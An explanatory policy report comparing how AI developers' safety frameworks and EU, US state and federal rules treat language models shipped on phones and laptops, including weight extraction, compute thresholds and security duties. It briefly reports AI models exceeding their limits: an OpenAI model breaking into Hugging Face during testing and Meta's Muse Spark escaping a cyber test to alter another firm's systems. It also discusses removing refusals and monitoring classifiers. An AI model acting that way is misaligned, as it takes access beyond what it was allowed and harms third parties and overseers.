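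Those protections would not transfer easily to a device. Anthropic (2026) still keeps its October 2024 plan for them on the policy's web page, and the plan has four layers: access rules that vary with the user, classifiers that scan requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring that examines the answers afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks. A laptop could run the classifiers itself, which would use some memory and reduce speed, but its owner could disable them. The slower monitoring works only if the text reaches Anthropic, and many on-device features exist to keep text on the machine.

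The plan's security measures are even harder to reconcile with shipping models on devices. Anthropic describes giving employees temporary access to weights only with a justification, approval and a hardware key. It wants research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and it plans to plant fake weights to catch intruders. Installing the real weights on customers' phones would defeat these controls. The plan therefore in effect rules out device shipping for any model that needs ASL-3 protections, although Anthropic doesn't state such a ban. It doesn't imply anything about whether weaker models can be shipped this way. Whatever the model, a deal to put Claude on a manufacturer's phones would probably get extra scrutiny, because the officer in charge of the policy reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships.

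OpenAI has two frameworks and is rewriting the older one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks "frontier capabilities" in three areas, one of which is biology and chemistry. The *Frontier Governance Framework* followed on 28 May 2026, with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and a separate section on security. OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

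Less than three months later, OpenAI decided that its Preparedness Framework needed replacing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and the company had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

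The measures announced with the rewrite depend even more on OpenAI running the model itself. According to Constantin, new classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. They add about 20% to the computation. OpenAI requires them for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models, and for any use of Astra with tools. A phone could perhaps run such a classifier, but the alert would reach nobody unless the phone reported its owner's activity to OpenAI.

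OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the company's main protections as model alignment, sandboxing (running the model in a closed environment), safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. Of these, only alignment is in the weights. OpenAI has already published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so it needs rules for weights outside its control whether or not it ever ships a model on devices. Anthropic can perhaps leave such rules undecided while it serves Claude from servers.

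### Samsung's on-device framework

Samsung's framework is a five-page document with no date or version number, apparently from 2025. It opens with the observation that consumer electronics increasingly run AI on the device. Its stated aims are to protect privacy, make the systems reliable and reduce the risk from malicious attacks, while "keeping Fairness, Transparency and Accountability".

Samsung's framework has two main processes. The process for data and models covers where training data comes from, whether it is suitable and how Samsung tracks it. Samsung also uses a checklist of safety principles and model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) to identify a particular model's risks.

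The other process is the safety testing, and it covers each AI model, with no exception for small ones. Samsung runs public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. It then uses red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, in four phases:

- In planning, Samsung's reviewers and the model's developers decide which threats to consider and what the tests should achieve.
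- In analysis and design, they assess the model's risks and choose benchmarks, other models to compare it with, and hostile tests.
- In evaluation and testing, they attack the model by hand and with automated tools, in an environment separate from the live product.
- In operation and maintenance, the developers fix what the testers found, by retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluation team arranges a second assessment.

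Samsung's process is closer to ordinary quality control than to a frontier framework, which is a strength in some ways. It would always include a 3-billion-parameter model that summarises messages, while Google's full assessment might never do so. Samsung can also put a different model in the product, which a company committed to its own flagship model might be slower to do.

Benchmarks for toxicity and bias measure how the finished model behaves with its safety training in place, so they are the wrong tests for risks that arise after extraction. A model could do very well on them and still be able to help with a cyberattack once someone had retrained it. Samsung doesn't mention weapons or hacking ability, and it gives no pass mark for any test, so outsiders can't tell what result would keep a model off a phone. The framework also has no rule against the theft of weights. Samsung asks the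 red team to analyse security requirements and model possible threats, so the team could consider extraction, but the framework doesn't tell it to.

In the Seoul commitments, Samsung promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks, with thresholds and examples. This document has neither, and it is about something else. That could be seen as a breach, but Samsung has a fair defense. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and if the company has never built one, it has nothing to set thresholds for. That defense would no longer hold if its models became much more capable.

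Samsung doesn't appear to have replaced the framework since. The company's AI ethics principles, last updated on 26 June 2026, still refer to the framework by the same name. In them, Samsung promises risk prevention "in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose", which could justify stricter testing for a stronger model, but it doesn't explain how it would measure that level.

Samsung's framework also doesn't address models that come from another company, such as Gemini Nano on the Galaxy S26. Samsung may put that model through the same process as its own models, or it may rely on Google. If Google treats Gemini Nano as too small for its frontier framework, neither company's rules guarantee that anyone has tested the model on that phone for dangerous capabilities.

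### What companies publish about testing shipped models

A framework describes what a company intends to do. Published test results would show whether the company had tested the model people have on their devices, but such results are hard to find. Samsung includes no results in its framework and doesn't promise any.

Google publishes more, but about its largest models. On one page, Google DeepMind refers readers to its safety reports for full results and its model cards for summaries. The page features the report on Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted model, and doesn't mention Gemini Nano.

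Google may still have tested Gemini Nano. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes content policies and stress tests for the company's AI in general, separate from the frontier framework. The policies cover child safety, sexual content, medical information and dangerous content. A scam detector or proofreading tool in Chrome probably goes through tests of this kind. The content filters for Phi Silica cover similar categories. These categories are sensible for a product whose users mostly mean no harm, but tests based on them don't reveal much about what an expert could get out of the weights.

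Outsiders can do some of the testing themselves when a shipped model is closely related to an open one. Anyone can download the small Gemma 4 models, train away their refusals and measure their remaining capabilities, and most of the results should carry over to Gemini Nano 4 when it arrives on phones. If Google compresses the shipped version heavily, tests of the open model would probably overstate the shipped version's knowledge, which is a safer error than understating it.

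Apple's 20-billion-parameter model is harder to test because independent researchers have neither an openly released relative nor an extracted copy of its weights. They can send it requests through an app, but they can't retrain it to find out what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Keeping the weights secret makes the model harder to misuse, but it also means the public must rely on whatever worst-case testing Apple chooses to do and publish.

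### Whether small models are too weak to matter

Developers can reasonably defend this approach. A model of 3 or 4 billion parameters stores far less knowledge than a frontier model and reasons less well. No company can run months of expert testing on every small model it builds, so it makes sense to concentrate on the models that might be dangerous. Google DeepMind argues similarly that a model below all its thresholds is acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm.

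A model that fits in 4 GB is very likely well short of developers' thresholds for automating AI research and for critical cyberattack risk. The evidence is indirect: the best hosted models seem to be only now reaching those thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models, did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, though it found this increasingly hard to rule out. OpenAI concluded only this August that one of its models might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The margin is probably smaller for the lower weapons thresholds, since Anthropic already applies the protections tied to its own weapons threshold.

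None of the frameworks compared here contains direct evidence, which would be a published test of a shipped model, with its refusals removed, against the same thresholds. Google's statement about models below the thresholds is true almost by definition, but it applies only to models that somebody has assessed, so it can't show that a small model is safe if Google never assesses it because of its size.

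The defence also gets weaker with time, because the companies define "frontier" relative to the most advanced models. Those models keep improving, while the dangerous level of ability stays roughly the same. In a few years a phone might run a model as capable as the best hosted models of 2026. It could do everything that made those models worth testing, but it would be far behind the newest ones, so it would not count as frontier AI under the Seoul commitments and Google would have no obligation to assess it in full. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting on every model it deploys publicly, but Google can avoid it only by choosing to use its optional check.

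Developers can also misjudge a model's abilities. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. That model was advanced and far larger than any on a phone, so the incident doesn't show that small models are dangerous. OpenAI held the weights, so it could respond by pausing some of its training and adding monitoring. A developer that had underestimated a model on people's devices could not do the same for copies extracted from those devices.

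The developers are probably right that testing would find little in the models of 3 or 4 billion parameters on sale today. It's harder to be confident about a 20-billion-parameter model that a company may have distilled from a much stronger one. The lighter check in Google's framework would be proportionate for both, because it uses general benchmarks and a few automated tests instead of months of expert work. Google could require it for any model whose weights leave its servers, and publish the result.

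## How European Union law classifies a model shipped in an app

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, whether the weights are on a server, a phone or a public download page. These duties probably cover a small language model in a browser or operating system if its developer trained it on enough data. Such a model normally doesn't qualify for the lighter duties that apply to open-source models. It is also currently too small to fall under the much heavier duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models.

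Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### Whether the model is general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of tasks competently and can go into many different products, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A model shipped on devices can therefore still meet the definition. The definition gives no measure of generality, so the Commission added an indicative criterion. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications)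 and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

Developers can work out the number of operations from the hours their chips ran, or estimate it from the size of the model and its training data. For many language models the estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because a model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

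A model with 3 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens, for example, takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12), or about 2.5 × 10^23, operations to train. That is two and a half times the threshold for general-purpose models and about 40 times below 10^25, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, which would not change either result. A model of the same size would fall below the lower threshold if its developer used fewer than about 5.6 trillion tokens, and would need more than 550 trillion to reach the higher one.

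The European Commission based the lower line on eight widely used models, which it describes without naming:

| Example | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 0.75 × 10^23 |
| B, images | 1 billion | Estimated from chip hours | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| C, language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| G, language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
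| D, language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| F, language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| E, language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| H, language | 1 billion | Estimated from chip hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The model with the most parameters is the only one clearly below the threshold, while a model less than a sixth of its size is above it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, which would have included all eight models. The Commission explains that its earlier examples below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and that it decided these examples were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

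Chrome's 4-billion-parameter version of Gemini Nano would reach the threshold at about 4.2 trillion training tokens, and the 2-billion version at about 8.3 trillion. Apart from model A, every model in the table with a token count used more than 8.3 trillion, so both versions are probably above the threshold. Microsoft's Phi Silica may be below it. If it has the reported 3.3 billion parameters and Microsoft trained it on as many tokens as model A, the total is only about 0.65 × 10^23.

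Phi Silica could still count as general-purpose, because the Commission includes models below the compute threshold if they are good at a wide range of tasks. It also excludes models above the threshold that can do only a few things well, such as a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations. Apple's small model for predicting when a battery will finish charging does only one task, so it falls outside the definition. Chrome uses Gemini Nano to detect scams, but Google would struggle to argue that this makes the model narrow, because outside developers can send it their own prompts, as they can with Apple's language model.

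### Counting distillation and synthetic data

Companies often build small models with the help of larger ones, so the total depends on how much of the larger model's computation they must include. For the 10^23 line, developers count only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 line, the European Commission wants a cumulative figure that generally includes all the computation behind the model's abilities. It gives rules for three common cases:

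- If a developer distils a small model from a larger one, it can leave out the computation used to train the larger model.
- If it trains on synthetic data that isn't public, it must include the computation used to generate that data, even the parts it threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts all 100. Public synthetic data adds nothing.
- If it starts from existing weights, it must include the computation that produced them.

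Two small models of the same size could therefore have very different training compute totals. A developer that trims a larger model's weights and continues training, instead of distilling the model, would apparently have to count all of the larger model's training compute, so a small model trimmed from a parent above 10^25 floating-point operations would also be above that threshold.

Distillation can also add a lot to a small model's compute total. The Commission exempts the compute used to train the parent, but not the compute the parent uses to produce the outputs that the small model learns to imitate. Under the general rule, that compute should probably count. At two operations per parameter per token, a parent with 350 billion parameters that processed all 14 trillion tokens in the earlier example would perform 9.8 × 10^24 operations. Adding the small model's own training brings the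 total to just over 10^25.

This is an extreme case, because developers don't have to use the parent for every token and many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. But it shows that a 3-billion-parameter model could in principle cross the threshold for systemic risk. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, and could argue at the same time that the model's abilities are far below those of the most advanced models. The developer would have to prove this, though ordinary benchmark results should be enough for a model that small.

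The Commission does not say directly whether a distilled model is legally separate from its parent. It treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it names distillation and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A copy compressed to 4 bits is clearly still the same model. A small model distilled from a hosted one would inherit its parent's systemic-risk classification if the two counted as the same model. That seems unlikely when the small model had a large pretraining run of its own, and the exemption for the parent's training makes more sense if the two can be separate.

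### Whether a company has placed it on the market

A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. The European Commission gives the example of a model in a mobile app released through app stores. It also lists offering a model through a programming interface, uploading it to a public repository, and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure.

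Browsers and operating systems are covered even though they are not on the list, because the guidelines repeat a passage from the Act's preamble about companies that build their own model into their own product. When such a company puts the product on the market, it also places the model on the market. Google does this with Chrome, Microsoft with Windows and Apple with iOS. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, a set of answers about the guidelines, lists "integration into applications" alongside downloads and cloud services.

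EU law treats a model as placed on the market whether a company installs it on customers' machines or offers it through a hosted chatbot. This classification does not depend on who ends up with the weights, so placing a model on the market does not by itself mean that a company has published its weights.

The guidelines do help with phones that carry another company's model, such as Samsung's Galaxy S26 with Gemini Nano. A company that develops a model and first supplies it to another company in the EU is the model's provider, the legal term for whoever has the duties. The company that builds the model into a product may be the provider of the resulting AI system, which has separate rules. Google would therefore be responsible for Gemini Nano as a model, even if it had supplied the model to Samsung outside the EU. But if Google had supplied it outside the EU and clearly ruled out distribution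 in the EU, Samsung would become the model's provider.

People who retrain an extracted model will rarely become providers. The Commission's indicative test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The attempt in *Deep Ignorance* to restore filtered knowledge used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, and therefore about 0.05% of the computation. Removing refusals usually takes less, so someone who stripped them from a shipped model and sold the result would probably stay far below the threshold. The underlying question, however, is whether the retraining significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

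### Enforcement and newer guidance

According to the European Commission's summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This transition period covers the Gemini Nano of 2024 but not Apple's third-generation models, which reached iPhones this September. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

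The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market, though a recall would not reach extracted copies.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, has since published a longer set of questions and answers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that it covers retrained models, open-source models and incident reports, and that the office expects to rely mainly on technical talks with companies before using its formal powers. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on its AI Act help site, notes that the Commission may change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. Neither source mentions guidance on models shipped on devices, so the app-store example seems to be the closest the Commission has come to addressing them.

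The 10^23 criterion also appears to still apply after this summer's changes to the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July, describes it as current. The changes include a new ban that could affect image generators shipped on devices. From 2 December 2026, a company may not put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to models of any size. Regulators may have to decide whether a filter that a laptop's owner can delete is a reasonable measure.

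### The open-source exemption

All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these last three duties unless the model has systemic risk.

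According to the European Commission, a licence is open source under the Act only if it lets anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to non-commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Proportionate safety restrictions are allowed, so Google's policy on prohibited uses would not by itself disqualify Gemini Nano. A typical proprietary licence doesn't qualify because it doesn't let people alter the model and pass it on.

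The provider must also publish the weights, together with information about the model's architecture and use, in a form that lets people run and modify the model. Google does not meet this requirement just by installing a model file with Chrome. An extracted copy on Hugging Face would not qualify either, because the uploader can't grant rights that belong to Google. Apple's models have a further problem, because people have to buy Apple hardware to get them and the Commission does not consider access open if people have to pay for it.

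Companies that ship proprietary models therefore have all five duties. They have much of the exposure of an open release but don't get the exemption. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and innovation and are already transparent, not as compensation for exposure, so this treatment is less unfair than it sounds. A model with a secret architecture and a licence against alteration adds little to research, innovation or transparency.

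The relief is also fairly small. It spares companies from preparing documentation and paying for a representative, but large companies already need both for their hosted models, so it probably has little influence on whether they publish a model or ship it inside a product.

Google may still be able to argue for the exemption. Its open Gemma 4 models appear to meet the conditions, and it is deriving the next Gemini Nano from them. If the Commission regards Gemma 4 and the new Nano as stages in one model's lifecycle, Google could argue that it has already released that model under an open licence. The argument is weaker if Google changes the model substantially and does not release the altered weights. The guidelines do not address this case.

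### Security duties in the Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. It does not list Apple, Samsung or Meta. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. The Act still requires companies that haven't signed to protect any systemic-risk model adequately, but they must find their own way to show that they do.

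In Commitment 6, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are "publicly available for download". For other models, the duties last until the developer securely deletes the parameters or they become publicly available for download.

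The exemption rests on the disputed idea that stealing a model adds little danger when a better one is free to download. It is also narrowed by the chapter's use of "model", which normally means a model with systemic risk. A small open model such as Gemma 4 E2B would therefore not qualify for the comparison, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B probably would, since training a model of that size passes 10^25 operations after about 4 trillion tokens. The comparison is between single versions, so a signatory could claim the exemption for a weakened version of a model and still have to protect the full one.

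Suppose Google shipped a model with systemic risk inside Chrome. Anyone can install Chrome for free, and the browser then downloads the model from Google as a separate file, so the model's weights would be publicly available for download in the ordinary sense of the words. Google's duties under Commitment 6 would end as soon as the model shipped. Other signatories would also no longer have to protect any model less capable than the one in Chrome.

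The phrase could also mean that a developer has deliberately published the weights for people to take and use. A model inside a browser would then still count as unreleased, and Google's duties would continue. The Future of Life Institute text lists many protections for unreleased weights. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores the weights, prevent copying to unmanaged devices, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, so a developer could propose encryption tied to a security chip in each laptop.

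Even so, it would have trouble meeting the required standard. Signatories must plan for attackers as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The standard assumes these attackers start without any access to the target, but a customer already has a copy of the file on their own machine. If the duties continue after shipping, they would in practice rule out most device-shipped models with systemic risk.

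The wording fits deliberate publication better. One safety measure suggested elsewhere in the chapter is to widen access gradually by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially", which describes a choice about publishing weights. The commitment is also meant to prevent unauthorised releases, so it would be strange if a leak freed the developer from its duties.

But under this reading, a signatory could end its security duties by posting the weights on Hugging Face, yet would probably breach them by shipping the same weights encrypted inside an app, where fewer people could get them. By its own terms, the chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which gives no reason to prefer the more exposed option. The AI Office might therefore look at the product itself, since weights that anyone can download free in a readable file are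 close to published, unlike encrypted weights on an expensive phone.

Under either reading, a signatory must determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before placing it on the market. The model's safeguards must also withstand jailbreaks and retraining, given how the signatory plans to distribute it. A developer would struggle to show this for a dangerous model on millions of laptops, because refusals are easy to remove. For such a model, these requirements probably matter more than the meaning of "publicly available for download".

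For now the question is hypothetical, because no model known to ship on devices appears to be in the systemic-risk class. Apple's largest on-device model has 20 billion parameters. If Apple had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples, and used every parameter for every token, training would have taken about 4.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than half the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. The total would be likely to exceed the threshold only if Apple had used a lot of compute for distillation or had made the model by trimming a larger one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

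Better small models won't necessarily end up in the class either. Like the companies' definitions of "frontier", the class is relative, and the European Commission says the level of capability it has in mind will rise as the most advanced models improve. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They have urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold because they expect hundreds of models to exceed it within a few years. If the Commission raises the threshold, phone models could become more capable and still stay outside Commitment 6.

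## How rules in the United States and China classify it

California, New York and Illinois also use a compute threshold, set at ten times the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Under their laws, installing a model on someone's phone counts as deploying it, but no model known to run on a phone is anywhere near the threshold. Federal officials have focused on published weights, and the two federal measures based on that approach are no longer in force. China regulates generative AI as a service to the public and sets no minimum size, so its rules can apply to small models that the American rules don't cover.

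### What counts as deployment in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". (A foundation model, in turn, is a general model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.)

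The current version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two definitions (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes it as the third state law built on this template.

All three states' definitions of deployment exclude making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends the exclusion to "researching" the model, so a gated download for academics might not count as deployment there. Shipping a model in a browser for the general public fits none of these exclusions.

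Supplying a model to someone who buys a phone or installs a browser counts as deployment, because that person is a third party who has been given the model to use. A proprietary licence that forbids copying and modification doesn't change this, because the definition lists those as alternatives to use. Hosted chatbots and public downloads also meet the definition. Like "placing on the market" in European law, "deployment" covers every channel, so the term doesn't help determine whether a model inside an app has been published.

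The threshold of 10^26 operations excludes today's shipped models. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token. At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemini Nano would need about 4,200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than 100 times the largest training set in the European Commission's examples. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model would need about 830 trillion, even if every parameter were used to process every token.

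A small model could still cross the 10^26 threshold if a developer made it by modifying a larger one. The state laws count the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". If a company trimmed a frontier model to fit on a laptop and then trained it a little more, the total would apparently exceed 10^26 before the extra training began. If the company instead distilled a new model from the frontier model, only the new model's own training would clearly count. The state laws have no equivalent of the European Commission's rule on the computation used to generate private synthetic data.

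New York's frontier AI law probably doesn't cover a phone maker that only installs another company's model. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), also by Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Samsung would therefore not become one by putting Gemini Nano on the Galaxy S26, even if Gemini Nano were a frontier model. Companies that retrain a model are more likely to be covered. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

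### What a developer would owe for a shipped frontier model

A company that put a frontier model on laptops would have to publish a transparency report by launch day. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The company must publish a new report for each substantially modified version, so a routine browser update that installs such a version could require one.

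None of the three laws directly bans releasing a model for being too dangerous. New York's original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley notes that the amendment removed this ban and left a law about transparency and reporting. Large developers must still comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that promised not to ship a model above some level of risk could break the law by shipping it.

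Those frameworks must also describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes and transfers. The phrase is ambiguous, as it is in the Seoul commitments, because the states define deployment but not release. A developer clearly deploys a hosted model without releasing its weights. It could argue that a model locked inside an app is also deployed but unreleased, but it would then have to explain how it protects the file from the device's owner. New York's original wording covered models "within the large developer's control", which leaves out extracted copies. That wording would not have settled whether an installed copy that the developer can still replace was covered.

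Extraction alone wouldn't trigger an incident report under any of the current laws. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The original New York law would have required a report much sooner, because it covered theft and inadvertent release of weights whenever there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The original rule is better for extraction, since a copy posted online can circulate for months before anyone uses it to hurt people.

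California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that this might require further legislation. California and Illinois also encourage, but don't require, developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold. From 2027, a California department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it must keep them fitted to models at the frontier. The review therefore seems more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it enough to cover models that run on phones.

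### The clause on distilled models

New York briefly had a rule that could have covered smaller models. The original RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for its final training run cost more than $5 million. Training the larger model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

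The clause would have caught fewer phone models than one might expect. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, which are plausible round numbers. Then $5 million buys about 2.9 × 10^24 operations:

| Illustrative model | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^23 | $0.4 million |
| 20 billion parameters, 4 billion used at a time, 36 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10^23 | $1.5 million |
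| 20 billion parameters, all used, 36 trillion tokens | 4.3 × 10^24 | $7.5 million |

Only the last of these would have exceeded the threshold. Its developer could still have argued that a phone model's capabilities weren't similar to its parent model's. The duties also applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, so a company that distilled somebody else's model might have had no duties.

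The amended act repeals the original article and defines a frontier model by computation alone. Cooley confirms that legislators removed both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold. A newly trained small model now falls outside all three state laws, no matter how capable the model it was distilled from was.

This is a gap, given how much a small model can inherit from its parent, but there is a reasonable case for leaving it open for now. A developer can estimate computation before training starts but can't know in advance how closely a distilled model will match its parent, and California tells its officials to favour definitions developers can apply early. As a compromise, the rules could require an inexpensive capability test for any model distilled from a frontier model, and impose the full duties only if the result was worrying.

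### "Widely available" weights in federal policy

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that asked for a report on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are "widely available". The first term covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order didn't define "widely available", but gave public posting on the internet as an example.

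The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had to work out what "widely available" meant. In its February 2024 request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, it asked whether the definition should depend on the number of recipients, and suggested 10,000 entities, a million entities or open publication as possible cut-offs. It also asked whether local hosting and edge deployment (running a model on or near the user's device) had different risks and benefits from access through a server.

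Google's model reaches hundreds of millions of devices, so on a literal count of recipients it would have easily passed the million mark without Google ever publishing it.

NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), is about open models in the usual sense. In its fact sheet, NTIA calls them "open-weight" and says they let developers build on and adapt earlier work. A proprietary model inside an app doesn't allow that, so the report's conclusions probably weren't meant for it. NTIA also treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the executive order's definition, which excludes both versions of Gemini Nano in Chrome. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model is large enough, but it would also have to be dangerous enough to meet the definition.

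NTIA concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted in Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary. It based this on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what other technology already makes possible. NTIA thought the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor open models so it could act if the evidence changed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

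### The rescinded export rule

A week before that, the outgoing administration had issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first American rule to control the export of model weights. Companies would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some trusted companies and countries. The rule did not control published weights. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, much as the European Code of Practice does in its security commitment.

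Installing a model on a phone in another country would have been an export, since the weights physically leave the United States. The wider export regulations treat technology as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Gemma 4 meets this test because its Apache licence lets anyone redistribute the model. A typical model shipped on devices doesn't, however many people have the file, because its licence forbids copying.

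So the export rule would probably have classed a device-shipped model as closed. If Google had put a model above the threshold in Chrome, it might have needed permission to let people abroad download it, while a competitor could have published equally powerful weights without permission. That seems backwards if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign adversaries, but it makes more sense if regulators think published weights can't be controlled.

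No company had to test this reading, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply two days later.

### Federal review in 2026

The US government now runs a voluntary safety review for AI models and has disclosed little about it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the review "apparently" excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models by the chip maker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. He also doubts that the review is truly voluntary, because the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls.

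MacCarthy's main example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a cybersecurity test through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. When MacCarthy wrote in August, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He thinks it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from review because of that plan.

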